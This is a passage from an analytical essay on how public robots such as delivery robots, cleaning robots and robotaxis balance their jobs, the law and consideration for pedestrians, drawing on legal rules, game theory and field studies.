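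Before deploying its self-driving cars, a manufacturer must show that it has the insurance, bond or funds to pay court judgments for death, injury or damage. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how a car drives itself from the person in the driving seat to an authorised company.

Responsibility is harder to assign for delivery robots with remote operators. When Coco's operator steered a robot through a Chicago bus shelter, the operator made the choice, as a driver would have, but the company had decided how to train that person and what the cameras would show. It seems sensible to make the company answer to the city in such cases, because residents can't see whether a human or the software was in control. The company can then work out the cause internally.

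### How rules reach the machine

Most rules reach a robot through engineers, who read the law and write software and maps to match. In California, when a traffic law changes, a self-driving car's manufacturer must update the car's system by the day the change takes effect. If a customer owns the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself on public roads until it has the released updates, whereas a human driver who missed the news about a new law could keep driving.

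Rules about place usually become geofences, which are boundaries on a digital map that the robot must not cross. The path cleaner could use one to stay off private driveways. California also requires robotaxi companies to accept temporary geofences from emergency officials. If a gas main breaks, for example, a fire officer can send a message marking out the surrounding streets. The company then has two minutes to instruct its cars to leave or avoid those streets for as long as the officer specifies. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave.

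Loke imagined robots downloading local rules as they moved between areas, and some of the tools for this exist. The Mobility Data Specification, a data format that Los Angeles's transport department launched in 2018 for shared scooters, lets a city publish speed limits, no-go areas and caps on vehicle numbers for companies' software to read. Its second version also covers delivery robots. A city could apply such a cap to the shopper's entourage of robots. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers require councils to supply their traffic orders, such as speed limits and road closures, as data.

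American road agencies can use a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, to publish where and when roadworks are taking place. A robotaxi with this information could plan a route around a closed lane before its cameras detected a cone. But a crew that starts early or moves its cones at night may not update the feed, and drivers have to obey the cones even when the feed is wrong. The data can make unexpected closures less common, but the car still needs to recognise cones.

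### What resists coding

A speed limit is easy to program because the robot only has to compare two numbers. Florida's ban on unreasonable interference has no number in it. An engineer might translate it into a rule to stay at least a metre from every pedestrian. A robot could obey that rule and still block the only dropped kerb on the street, where someone in a wheelchair needs to cross. The engineer can add rules about kerbs, doorways and bus stops, but the list will probably never be complete.

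Technical standards don't fill the gap either. ISO 13482, the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, covers obstacles, snow, slopes and steps, but van der Schoor and colleagues point out that it omits crowd density, unspoken social norms and people's misbehaviour. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, does cover machines that move by themselves among people. It requires human oversight but is vague about when and how to exercise it, which is awkward when a robot guides visitors around a city centre with no technician nearby.

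Hand signals cause a different problem, because officers can set a new traffic rule on the spot. The car has to work out whether the person waving is entitled to direct traffic, what the gesture means, and whether it is meant for this car or the one behind. Hogan asks what the car should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive.

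The car also has to track how long an instruction lasts. A raised hand means that the driver should stop and wait until the officer waves her on. If a lorry then hides the officer, a human driver remembers that he is there and keeps waiting. A program that checks for a raised hand in each new camera image would find none and set off, and something like this may have happened in the collision behind Waymo's recall. If the car were instead made to wait for a clear signal from the officer, it would block the junction when he walked away because the traffic lights were working again.

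One solution is to involve a person. If police or roadworks divert a driverless lorry, California requires a remote worker to follow the directions given. If the detour conflicts with the lorry's legal height, length or weight limits, the company must park it legally and assess whether it can take that route. This works for an occasional detour, but it would be slow at a busy junction where an officer changes the signal every minute.

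"Due care" is the hardest rule to code because the law defines it by comparison with a person. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Engineers can approximate this standard by studying how good drivers slow down near parked vans or children, and a court can judge afterwards whether the car met it, but the car still has no complete test to apply beforehand.

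The same section of the Act also makes it an offence to drive without "reasonable consideration" for others, though only if the driving inconveniences somebody. A robotaxi's log would record its speed and its distance from a cyclist, but someone would probably have to ask the cyclist whether the car had inconvenienced her.

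## Prosocial conduct: consideration beyond job and law

Britain's offence of inconsiderate driving makes one kind of good manners a legal duty, but the law does not require most considerate behaviour. For example, nobody can fine a company because its robot hurried an old man along a footpath. Prosocial conduct, the top layer, covers consideration beyond what the law requires.

Psychologists usually define "prosocial" more strictly. *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition, "voluntary behavior intended to benefit others without guaranteed rewards to the helper". A path-cleaning robot doesn't volunteer, and it probably doesn't intend anything either, so under a strict reading no robot could be prosocial. Engineers need a definition they can test, which is a good reason to define this layer by other people's interests and leave out motives.

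### What prosocial conduct is not

Politeness is the outward form of consideration, and a robot can have either without the other. A cleaning robot that says "excuse me" and then forces the woman with the dog into the flower bed is polite only in form. If it instead waits silently until she has passed, it is considerate without saying anything polite. Polite forms are also largely arbitrary. *Appearing Respectful* (Buss, 1999) quotes David Hume's remark that a Spanish host leaves his house before his guest, while hosts elsewhere leave last, and that both mean the same thing by it.

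Conforming to social norms isn't enough to make a robot considerate either. Ribino and Lodato built software that lets a robot change its plans to follow norms. In their example, a robot collecting a packet from the post office sits on a free chair, then gives it up when an elderly person comes in. The robot follows every norm on its list, but it doesn't get tired from standing, so a considerate robot would have left the chair free. The software also lets the robot ignore a norm when nobody expects it to comply. That is reasonable if the aim is conformity, but a woman with a bad hip needs the chair whether or not she expects the robot to move.

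In cooperation, several parties work together and usually all gain. Two cars that share information about empty parking spaces both save time, and neither has to give anything up. But consideration can be one-sided, since the path cleaner gets nothing from the pedestrian it stops for.

Active help means doing something for a person that she would otherwise have to do herself or go without, such as warning her about a car. Most consideration only involves not making her day worse, for example by leaving her enough room to walk. Help can also be unwelcome, while people rarely mind being given room.

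Philosophers call good acts beyond duty supererogatory. When the path cleaner lights the ground for a cyclist who has lost her keys, that is probably supererogatory. The woman, however, is owed enough room to stay out of the flower bed, even if no law requires it. The top layer therefore contains both unenforced duties and optional kindnesses, and a manufacturer that treats all of it as optional will eventually cut something people had a right to expect.

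### Obedience to the unenforceable

Lord Moulton, a British judge, gave a speech about these unenforced duties, which *The Atlantic Monthly* printed in 1924, after his death. A blog post, *He is the enforcer of the law upon himself* (2018), reproduces long extracts. Moulton divides human action into three domains. In the domain of positive law, people must obey the law, and in the domain of free choice, they may do as they like. Between the two is "the domain of Obedience to the Unenforceable", where nobody can force people to act well but they still don't feel free to do as they like. Moulton calls this domain manners, in a broad sense that ranges from near-legal duty to good taste.

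Loke's top layer, considerate behaviour, belongs in Moulton's middle domain, between law and free choice. The robot's job mostly belongs under free choice, because nobody is obliged to deliver food by robot. On this view, manners limit what a company would otherwise be free to do, rather than being an extra that engineers add once the job and the law are taken care of.

Moulton thought that law and free choice were both encroaching on the middle domain. *How an Expert in Blowing Things Up Decided He Had Seen Enough* (Worner, 2016) quotes his complaint that some countries make laws about everything, while many people treat whatever the law leaves open as a matter of absolute choice. A robot company makes the second mistake if it concludes that it may line up its machines along a pavement because no permit condition forbids it.

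One part of Moulton's account doesn't apply to robots. He says that a person with manners enforces the law upon himself, which suggests that the person could be tempted to do otherwise. The path cleaner isn't tempted, and it stops because its engineers programmed it to. Moulton's description better fits the managers who decide whether to give up delivery time for courtesies that nobody can demand from them.

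### Showing respect and leaving people alone

The philosopher Buss argues that manners are part of morality. She says we acknowledge a person's dignity indirectly when we let her interests limit what we do, and directly when we treat her politely. She thinks respect requires both, so someone who never interferes with your choices but studies her fingernails whenever you talk to her still fails to treat you with respect.

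A robot that brakes ten centimetres from a pedestrian's shins avoids hitting her but does little else for her. If it slows down early and moves to one side, she can see that it has detected her and that she can keep walking. This is about as close as a cleaning machine gets to acknowledging her directly.

Buss thinks that accommodating people's interests usually matters more than being polite to them when the two conflict. A robotaxi is right to sound its horn loudly at a man stepping into traffic, even though doing so is rude. Buss also thinks that a courtesy becomes an empty gesture when the person receiving it can see that they are being harmed. The robot's "excuse me" in front of the flower bed therefore earns it no credit, and may well make the woman angrier.

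In *The Virtue of Civility*, Calhoun (2000) calls civility a basic virtue of social life. According to Love (2017), she thinks it consists of displaying respect, tolerance or considerateness. Love prefers a narrower view, that civility means disputing people's ideas without disrespecting the people who hold them. This view suits debates better than encounters on a pavement, where a pedestrian and a robot only need to settle who goes first.

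Between strangers, the display is usually very small. The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that people passing in the street glance at each other briefly and then look away, which shows that they have noticed each other but have no special interest. He called this civil inattention. Buss lists similar rules, such as neither avoiding eye contact nor staring, and neither crowding people nor being standoffish.

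Goffman's observation is a reason not to make public robots too friendly. A delivery robot that greets everyone on a busy street, or turns a camera to follow them, pays them more attention than a stranger should. The talking wall that Loke imagines, which lowers its volume when it detects a conversation, comes closer to what Goffman had in mind.

### Can a machine be considerate?

When we call a person considerate, we usually mean that she cares about how others are getting on. A machine without feelings can't be considerate in this sense. But a planner who lowers a kerb for wheelchair users is being considerate, and the kerb doesn't need feelings to help them. Similarly, a robot that stops for a pedestrian can put its designers' consideration into practice, even though they have never met the pedestrian.

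A charge of insincerity should be directed at the company behind a robot, because the robot itself can't be a hypocrite. Buss says that we would call someone a hypocrite if he were polite to a person and then went off to plot her murder. A company can be hypocritical too, for instance if it gives its robots big friendly eyes but lets them block wheelchair ramps.

It is harder to say whether the top layer needs more than behaviour. Suppose two robots both stop for the woman with the dog. The first would stop for any object in its path, including a litter bin. The second stops because it detects that she is a person with nowhere else to walk. Anyone watching only this encounter would rate them equally. But if a man in a wheelchair approached while either robot was on the street's only dropped kerb, the first would stop there and block his way, while the second would move off it.

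So the prosocial layer requires more than a single correct action. The robot's behaviour has to change when people's interests change, and a tester has to vary the circumstances to find out whether it does. The requirement still concerns only behaviour, though across many cases, so a robot could pass every test without feeling anything.

Words that normally report a feeling are an awkward exception. Ribino and Lodato's robot says "I'm sorry" without feeling sorry. This is probably harmless, since railway passengers hear recorded apologies for late trains without wondering whether they are sincere. It would be less innocent for a robot to simulate distress so that people stop and help it.

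### Robots that help people

Researchers have started studying how people react when delivery robots go beyond their job and actively help. In *More than just a Tool* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024), 12 people each spent about 40 minutes exploring a virtual city on a treadmill that let them walk in any direction. Robots and pedestrians in the city warned each other about oncoming vehicles, reported closed roads, picked up misplaced rubbish and helped with a toddler who had wandered out of a parent's sight.

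In interviews afterwards, half of the 12 participants were open to delivery robots having a social role. But seven said that robots should specialise in their job or at least put it first, and one questioned how effective a delivery robot could be if it kept stopping to help. Eight remarked that robots only follow their programming. All the participants were employees of the Honda Research Institute, where most of the researchers also worked, and none was older than 35, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Still, the worry that helping could interfere with the job is sensible.

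Chi and colleagues recommend that robots show emotional reactions, including frustration when they need help and appreciation after getting it. A thank-you signal seems fine, because it lets the helper know that the help worked. Simulated frustration is more dubious, because it uses people's sympathy for a creature in trouble to get free labour for a company.

The larger experiment, *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, tested whether watching others help makes people feel obliged to help robots. Chi and colleagues recruited 210 American adults online and showed them videos of a city in 2050 with about as many delivery robots as pedestrians. They randomly assigned each participant to watch people helping people, people helping robots, or robots helping people. The helpers warned about a car, reported a closed road and picked up misplaced rubbish. Participants then rated how far they themselves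 were obliged to help in similar situations, on a scale from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) and 5 (encouraged) to 10 (required).

Participants who had watched robots help people rated their own obligation to help a robot at 4.31 on average, compared with 2.23 for those who had watched people help robots and 1.58 for those who had watched people help people. All three groups rated their obligation to help a human at about 4.5, so watching robots help people made participants feel almost as obliged to help a robot as a human.

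Chi and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, and another of their results fits that explanation. After watching people help robots, participants rated such help by a pedestrian at 4.72, close to "encouraged", but rated their own obligation to help at less than half of that. They seem to have learned that other people should help without applying this to themselves.

Before watching any robot complete a helpful act, participants rated help from a robot 2.58 on average, about halfway between "allowed" and "encouraged". So they would have liked such help, but hardly saw it as a duty. This supports requiring robots to leave people room to walk while treating active help as optional.

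The experiment measured what people said minutes after watching videos of an imaginary future, and did not test whether they would actually stop to help a robot. Chi and colleagues also found that people more familiar with delivery robots credited them with more social intelligence and therefore felt less obliged to help them. The sense of obligation might fade as people get used to the robots.

### Passing help on

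A follow-up study, *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents* (Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025), measured actions. In it, 401 Americans played an online game in which they collected tokens from four rooms. Partway through each 90-second round, one player got stuck behind doors of the wrong colour. The other player could free them by entering the room, but the instructions didn't mention this, and a rescue earned no tokens. A robot or a human rescued some participants in the first two rounds, and these participants could rescue a different player in the last two. Others never received help.

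| Who rescued the participant earlier | Who needed rescue later | Rescue rate, round 3 | Rescue rate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot | A human | 66.7% | 73.9% |
| A human | A human | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Nobody | A human | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| A human | A robot | 51.5% | 64.7% |
| A robot | A robot | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Nobody | A robot | 32.9% | 35.7% |

Participants who had received help were about twice as likely to rescue a human as those who hadn't. Whether a robot or a human had helped them made no detectable difference. They also rescued robots more often than participants who hadn't been helped, though less often than they rescued humans.

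Gratitude isn't the only possible explanation. Being rescued also teaches a player that rescue is possible and how the doors work, and the most common reason people gave for not helping was that they hadn't noticed the problem. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 45 people who never helped and said they had been unaware or unable, and the pattern held. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since it relies on people's own accounts of why they did nothing. The "humans" were actually software that replayed the recorded movements of earlier players, and participants learned this only at the end.

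The findings conflict over who benefits from a robot's good example. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gratitude to robot promotes prosocial behavior*, ran three studies with 582 participants in total. The last was a field experiment, in which people helped by a robot were then more helpful to that robot and to other humans, but not to other robots. *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* reports nearly the reverse. Its participants watched one robot help another and then played a dictator game, in which a player decides how much to share. Those who watched from the viewpoint of the robot being helped were more generous to a robot than those who watched from the helper's, but their behaviour towards people didn't change. The field experiment probably deserves the most weight for robots in public. If it is right, people helped by a delivery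 robot will be more helpful to that robot and to passers-by, but not to other companies' robots.

There is also evidence that robots can make people less generous. *Why We See Rescue Robots as Helpers, Not Heroes* (Zulkey, 2023) describes experiments by Szu-chi Huang and Fangyuan Chen in which people who watched robots clean up after a mudslide were less likely to give to a clothing drive than people who watched humans do it. Participants saw the robots as less courageous and less autonomous, and therefore less inspiring. But clearing mud was the robots' job, and the viewers received no help themselves, so we can learn little about consideration from these experiments. Still, the results make it risky to promise a city that helpful robots will make its residents kinder, and a better reason for a robot to warn someone about a car is to protect that person.

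### Should robots cooperate with each other first?

Public robots will increasingly meet other robots. A company can coordinate its own fleet from a central computer, but a delivery robot and a cleaning robot with different owners have no common controller, and their owners want different things. Loke argues in *Designed to Cooperate* that manufacturers should build such machines to try cooperation first and consider alternatives only if there are problems. For example, robots from rival companies would go in single file where a walkway narrows to leave space for pedestrians, even if this slowed the robots down. They would also warn each other of hazards and help a robot that had broken down.

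Loke takes two principles from Immanuel Kant's test for moral rules, which is to act only on a rule that you could want everyone to follow. One is "cooperate first", which he thinks everybody could adopt. The other, based on the economist John Roemer's work, is to ask what Loke calls the K-question, meaning which action the machine would want "all of us" to choose. A purely self-interested machine would instead choose what was best for itself, given what the others were doing.

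Loke illustrates both with the Stag Hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt it together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter gets *p* if they catch the stag together, *q* for a rabbit and *r* for hunting the stag alone and failing, where *p* > *q* > *r*.

Suppose two cleaning robots with different owners find a heavy branch across the path where their areas meet. It takes both robots to drag the branch away, but either can sweep leaves alone. Let *p* be 4, *q* be 2 and *r* be 0. The first number in each cell is robot A's payoff, and the second is robot B's.

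| | B pulls the branch | B sweeps leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls the branch** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A sweeps leaves** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Under "Cooperate first", both robots pull and each gets 4. The K-question has the same result because each robot gets 4 if both pull and 2 if both sweep, so each would prefer that both pull.

Loke says that cooperation is "clearly the best strategy" here, which is too strong. If B is going to sweep, A gets 0 by pulling and 2 by sweeping, so A should sweep too. If B will pull with probability *x*, A can expect 4*x* from pulling and a certain 2 from sweeping, so pulling is better only when *x* is more than one half. In general, *x* has to be greater than (*q* − *r*)/(*p* − *r*). If pulling alone also strained A's motor, so that *r* was −2, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

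In Loke's second case, the rabbit is bigger and tastier than the stag, so *p* < *q*. Suppose the leaves are blocking a drain and sweeping them is worth 4 to the robot that does it, while moving the branch is worth only 2 to each. "Cooperate first" still sends both robots to the branch, where they get 2 each. A robot that asks the K-question finds that it would want both of them to sweep. Each then gets 4 by working separately, and neither wrongs the other.

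The K-question is therefore the better principle when the robots know the payoffs. They often won't, because a delivery robot has little information about what a branch or a drain is worth to a cleaning robot's owner. "Cooperate first" needs less information, and Loke expects most encounters on shared streets to resemble the ordinary Stag Hunt. "Cooperate first" makes sense as a default that a robot drops when it has good evidence that cooperation would leave everyone worse off.

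The K-question also causes problems when the robots need to do different things. Suppose two robots meet at a gap wide enough for one. If both wait, they stay there indefinitely, and if both go, they jam. It helps to ask which rule everyone should follow instead of which action everyone should take. For example, the rule could be that the robot nearer the gap goes first.

It also matters who "all of us" includes. Two delivery companies might agree that their robots should travel side by side at full speed, which would suit both companies but no pedestrians. Loke's single-file example rightly includes pedestrians, but he leaves open whether the K-question can work in groups of people and machines.

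### Exploitation and certificates

Loke admits that a machine built to cooperate may lose out if the other party doesn't cooperate, whether through a fault or malice. The Stag Hunt shows only part of this risk. When A pulls the branch alone, it wastes its effort, but B gains nothing from A's failure because B gets 2 whether or not A pulls.

Suppose two robots meet on a narrow pavement. If both slow down and move over, each loses two seconds. If only one gives way, it loses six seconds and the other loses none. If neither does, both are stuck for half a minute. A company that knows its rival's robots always give way can program its own never to do so, and save two seconds at every meeting. The rival's robots then lose six seconds each time instead of two, and the rival's managers may well conclude that it is foolish to be considerate.

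Loke's principle allows a robot to try something else when cooperation fails. But a robot that retaliated by staying put would also hold up the people walking behind it. It would be better for the robot to let the other robot pass and for its owner to report the encounter to the city.

Loke also proposes that robots should be certified as "pro-social and cooperative" before they may operate in open urban spaces. Certification could involve something like a driving test, partly in simulation, that includes situations such as a delivery robot meeting a cleaning robot. In the branch example, certification would help by raising *x*, because each robot would have a reason to expect the other to pull. In the narrow pavement example, it could keep out robots that never give way.

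Loke concedes that no test can cover every situation. A certificate would also need renewing when the manufacturer changed the software, since an update meant to speed up deliveries could easily remove the good behaviour the examiners had seen.

A compulsory certificate would move the conduct it covers into the regulation layer. Moulton would probably have objected, because he measured a nation's greatness by how far it could trust people to behave well without being forced. But he was talking about citizens, whereas a company has a commercial reason to stop being considerate if its competitors gain from every courtesy it shows. A rule that binds them all would remove that reason. The city could reasonably limit the test to encounters that happen hundreds of times a day, such as passing on a narrow pavement, and let the company decide whether its robots should help with things like the cyclist's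 lost keys.

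## Job against consideration: giving way and getting the work done

The path cleaner stops cleaning whenever it stops for a pedestrian, so a robot that always gives way will never finish on a busy enough path.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the robot stands still whenever anybody is within a couple of metres, and each passer-by spends six seconds inside that distance. If people arrive independently and *m* of them are within range on average, the robot can move for a fraction e^(−*m*) of the time, where e is about 2.718. The last column of the table is for a job that takes 40 minutes on an empty path.

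| People passing per minute | Average number within range (*m*) | Share of time the robot can work | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 44 minutes |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 30 | 3 | 5% | over 13 hours |
| 60 | 6 | 0.25% | about 11 days |

These figures are rough. People often walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps in the flow, but a real robot needs time to start again after each stop. Still, going from 10 to 30 passers-by a minute makes the job take more than seven times as long, so a robot that works well on a quiet morning may get almost nothing done at noon.

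Driving around people instead of stopping can also leave work undone. The litter robot in Munich drove around people and missed much of the litter near them.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot often plans its path by predicting where each person nearby will walk and looking for a route that avoids them all. These predictions become less certain further ahead, so each person takes up a growing patch of floor in the robot's plan. In a dense crowd, the patches cover everything, so the software classes every way forward as unsafe. The robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements, while people get through the same crowd without trouble. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem, which he and Andreas Krause had explained in a 2010 paper.

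Trautman argues that better prediction isn't enough to solve this problem. Suppose a robot can predict everyone's path exactly, and three friends are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder across a corridor. Their predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot has to stop or go all the way round, even if the friends would have let it through. In one of Trautman's test runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

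People get through crowds by adjusting to each other. One person turns a shoulder, the other moves half a step, and a gap opens that neither could have found by treating the other's path as fixed. Trautman therefore wrote software that predicts everyone's paths together, including the robot's, and accounts for people making some room. He tested it in a study of 488 runs in a student dining hall at Caltech at busy times. At close to one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. An otherwise advanced planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to whatever was nearby could not cope above 0.55 people per square metre.

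*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the point that perfect prediction of each individual doesn't prevent freezing. *Frozone* (2020) takes a more cautious approach. The robot works out which pedestrians are likely to box it in, marks the area where it would get stuck, and steers away before reaching it. This suits a delivery robot that can take another route. It helps a cleaning robot less, because the crowded area is often the one it has to clean, though it can come back later.

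The freezing problem therefore no longer excuses a robot that can't move through an ordinary crowd. But Trautman's solution works partly by shifting some of the effort to people. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, found that people on the street work to accommodate delivery robots, which are in effect "granted passage". Turning a shoulder is easy for most people, and they do it for each other all day. It is harder for someone on crutches, and a robot that has learned from students in a dining hall to predict that people will make room may predict the same of her.

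### Playing chicken with a machine that always stops

People may also take advantage of a machine that they expect to make room for them. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to examine what happens at a crossing when the car is certain to stop. He modelled the encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

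Suppose a pedestrian gains *b* by crossing at once and loses *c* if a car hits her, and there is a chance *p* that an approaching car won't stop. Stepping out is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc*. Because *c* is enormous, even a small chance of a drunk or inattentive driver keeps her on the kerb. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball notes that pedestrians on most streets give way to cars even when they have the right of way. If she knows that a self-driving car will stop, *p* falls almost to zero, and she can cross whenever the car has room to brake. The car's best option is then to wait, since hitting her would be far worse. The Register (2016), covering the article when it first appeared online, pointed out that travel by self-driving car could become extremely slow.

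Millard-Ball made this prediction from a model, before robotaxis were common. The model leaves out ordinary manners, which stop most people from holding up a stranger just because they can. The prediction also depends on pedestrians being sure that the car will stop, and a company can change that with a software update.

A cleaning robot is even easier to hold up, because it moves so slowly that stepping in front of it carries little risk. *Walking with Robots* cites an earlier study in which children discovered they could interfere with a robot by playing with its sensors. But the airport passengers in *Walking with Robots* mostly moved out of the robots' way, and the trouble came from robots that stopped or moved at the wrong moment.

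### Stopping in the wrong place

*Walking with Robots* recorded six hours of video at a large European airport. It followed two commercial floor cleaners, one about chest-high and the other hip-high, and examined 40 short episodes in detail.

In one of these, a couple and a mother with her child are crossing a hall towards a moving robot. If the robot kept going, it would probably be gone before they arrived, but it halts directly in front of them. Both groups stop for a few seconds because they can't tell whether the robot is letting them pass or is stuck. They decide to walk round it, one group on each side. Then the robot sets off again into the path of the mother and child, and she has to pull the child along almost at a run to get clear.

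The researchers call this the halting problem, a term that two of them had already used for self-driving cars. People who stop to let someone through usually show it by looking up, stepping back or waving a hand. The robot gave the passengers no such signal when it stopped, and it started again without taking account of how they had responded. Its safety system worked, in that nobody got hurt, but the stop delayed both the cleaning and the passengers.

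The robots also failed to recognise which people belonged together. Three customers were queuing at a café when a robot headed for the gap between the first and second. Those two moved apart to let it through, but the robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second customer widened the gap further. The robot then turned and went round the far side of the queue, where the third customer had to move out of its way. A human cleaner would have recognised the queue and left that part of the floor until the customers had their coffee.

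A third episode took place outside a busy toilet, where people stood with their luggage, waiting for companions. The robot went back and forth about a metre from the doors. It drove between a couple and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its path, and eventually stopped right in front of the entrance. The passengers were using this space as a doorway and a waiting area, though a software engineer might describe it as open floor and their luggage as obstacles.

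The use of a space can also change within minutes. One robot was cleaning without trouble around a closed gate when a plane began to unload. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the stream of passengers, who had to walk around it until the cleaning supervisor drove it away manually. The airport knows when planes land, so it could presumably have sent the robot elsewhere beforehand.

Rescues like the supervisor's were only part of the work the robots needed. Cleaners started the robots, positioned them, maintained them and took over when a robot got too close to people. They also swept under the benches, where the robots couldn't reach, and sometimes cleaned again where a robot had already been. They preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. The airport considered the robots a success, and the researchers accept that the robots saved staff time, but add that they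 turned part of the cleaners' job into looking after "an incompetent robot". The robots' lack of consideration therefore also took up working time, but this was the cleaners' time and wouldn't appear in the robots' logs.

The researchers filmed only two robots at one airport, with cameras that passengers could see, and chose episodes because they were revealing, so we can't use the videos to estimate how often a robot splits a queue. They are still good evidence of what goes wrong when one does, and of how much a robot needs to detect beyond the distance to the nearest leg.

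### Counting near misses in Arizona

Starship delivery robots have carried food around Northern Arizona University's campus since 2019, travelling at about four miles an hour on paths shared with pedestrians and cyclists. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues at the university counted encounters in 187 hours of usable video, filmed at ten places on campus over five days in autumn 2021.

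Collisions are too rare to study in a week, so the researchers used a measure from traffic engineering called post-encroachment time. This is the time between either the robot or the person leaving the spot where their paths cross and the other arriving there. If a robot clears the spot and a student reaches it one second later, the post-encroachment time is one second. Gehrke and colleagues called an encounter dangerous if this time was 1.5 seconds or less, moderate if it was between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and normal if it was between 3 and 5 seconds. They left out encounters that people had started on purpose, such as pranks and games of chicken.

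They found 40 dangerous encounters and 66 moderate ones. Of the dangerous encounters, 38 involved pedestrians and two involved cyclists. The next table covers only the pedestrians.

| Severity | Encounters with pedestrians | Pedestrian swerved | Pedestrian took no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 38 | 21 | 14 |
| Moderate | 54 | 34 | 17 |
| Normal | 77 | 50 | 25 |

Pedestrians swerved in 105 of the 169 encounters (62%). Even in encounters that counted as normal, a pedestrian usually changed course. The robots often took evasive action too, so they weren't simply forcing their way through.

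In 12 encounters with pedestrians, the gap was zero. *Got robot delivery*, a Northern Arizona University news item about the research, says this means a collision. According to the report itself, a zero could also mean that part of the person's body was above the robot, which is less than two feet tall. Someone who stepped over a robot without touching it would also get a zero. The sample therefore includes at most 12 collisions, and possibly far fewer.

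It is also hard to assign blame from these figures. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, says the robots were at fault in most cases, whereas Gehrke and colleagues recorded that the robot reached the crossing point first in 57% of all encounters, and they treat arriving first as starting the conflict. But a robot that arrives first may have cut in front of someone, or may just have been ahead of a student who was looking at her phone. The more useful result is that encounters tended to be more severe when the robot got there first, and less severe when the two approached head-on and the person could see the robot coming.

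The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison with people. Students leaving a lecture often cross within a second and a half of each other without anyone calling it dangerous. The researchers took their limits from research on cars and bicycles, and admit the choice was somewhat arbitrary. A robot is harder to see than a student and can't step sideways as neatly, so a one-second gap is probably worse with a robot, but the study doesn't show how much worse.

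The conflicts clustered where paths were narrow or crossed each other, so the operator can avoid some of them through the choice of route. Gehrke and colleagues recommend routes that run alongside the main flow of pedestrians and cross it as seldom as possible. A robot on such a route needs to give way less often, which benefits both deliveries and pedestrians.

Under the simple stopping rule from the start of this section, a robot at the busiest site on this campus would hardly have moved until the next lecture began. In one 15-minute period, 938 pedestrians passed there, or about 63 a minute. But slowing robots down is a poor substitute for making them give way. In a model of robots on pavements, Guan found that compulsory yielding helped more than any other single measure, while speed limits alone could make conflicts worse because slower robots spent longer among the pedestrians.

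Gehrke and colleagues also showed people at the university videos of a pedestrian or cyclist dodging a robot, and asked how comfortable they would be doing the same. People who often ordered food by robot tended to be more comfortable getting out of the way, while those who had changed their route because of the robots tended to be less comfortable. Regular customers may be more used to the robots. They also get something in return for stepping aside, unlike other pedestrians.

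### Asking people to move

A human cleaner who finds someone standing on a dirty patch asks him to move, rather than waiting indefinitely or forcing her way through. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, tested whether a robot could do the same. In two online experiments, one set in a railway station with 61 participants and the other in a home with 93, a person's belongings were in the way of the cleaning. The researchers tried 15 ways of getting the person to cooperate, including explaining the robot's goal, pointing out the benefit of helping, joking, ordering and threatening.

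The friendly and neutral approaches were more acceptable and more effective than the hostile ones. Commands and threats made some participants afraid or defiant. This suggests that a robot doesn't have to be rude to get its work done. But the participants only imagined the situation, and someone running for a train may be less willing to cooperate. Babel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a small robot used only its movements to claim the right of way at a door. People let it go first only about half the time, and some said they would have preferred it to ask.

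Babel and colleagues also ran a field study at Ulm's main station, where they watched travellers encounter a real cleaning robot. Most people noticed it. About a third ignored it, and about one in four changed their pace or path to avoid it. Most travellers carried on as before, so a robot that asked each of them to move would have annoyed people who weren't in its way. A request makes more sense as a last step, when somebody has been standing on the dirty patch for a while and has room to move. If that person refuses or doesn't answer, the robot should clean somewhere else.

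### Waymo's assertive cars

On a road, a vehicle that gives way to one person can hold up a dozen others. A robotaxi that always lets other drivers go first at a four-way junction is polite to them, but it delays the bus behind it and its own paying passenger.

Waymo's cars used to drive like this in San Francisco. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a regular passenger who once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture from it. She had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, told Bindley that cars became disruptive when they were too passive, and that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for the service to grow in such a busy city.

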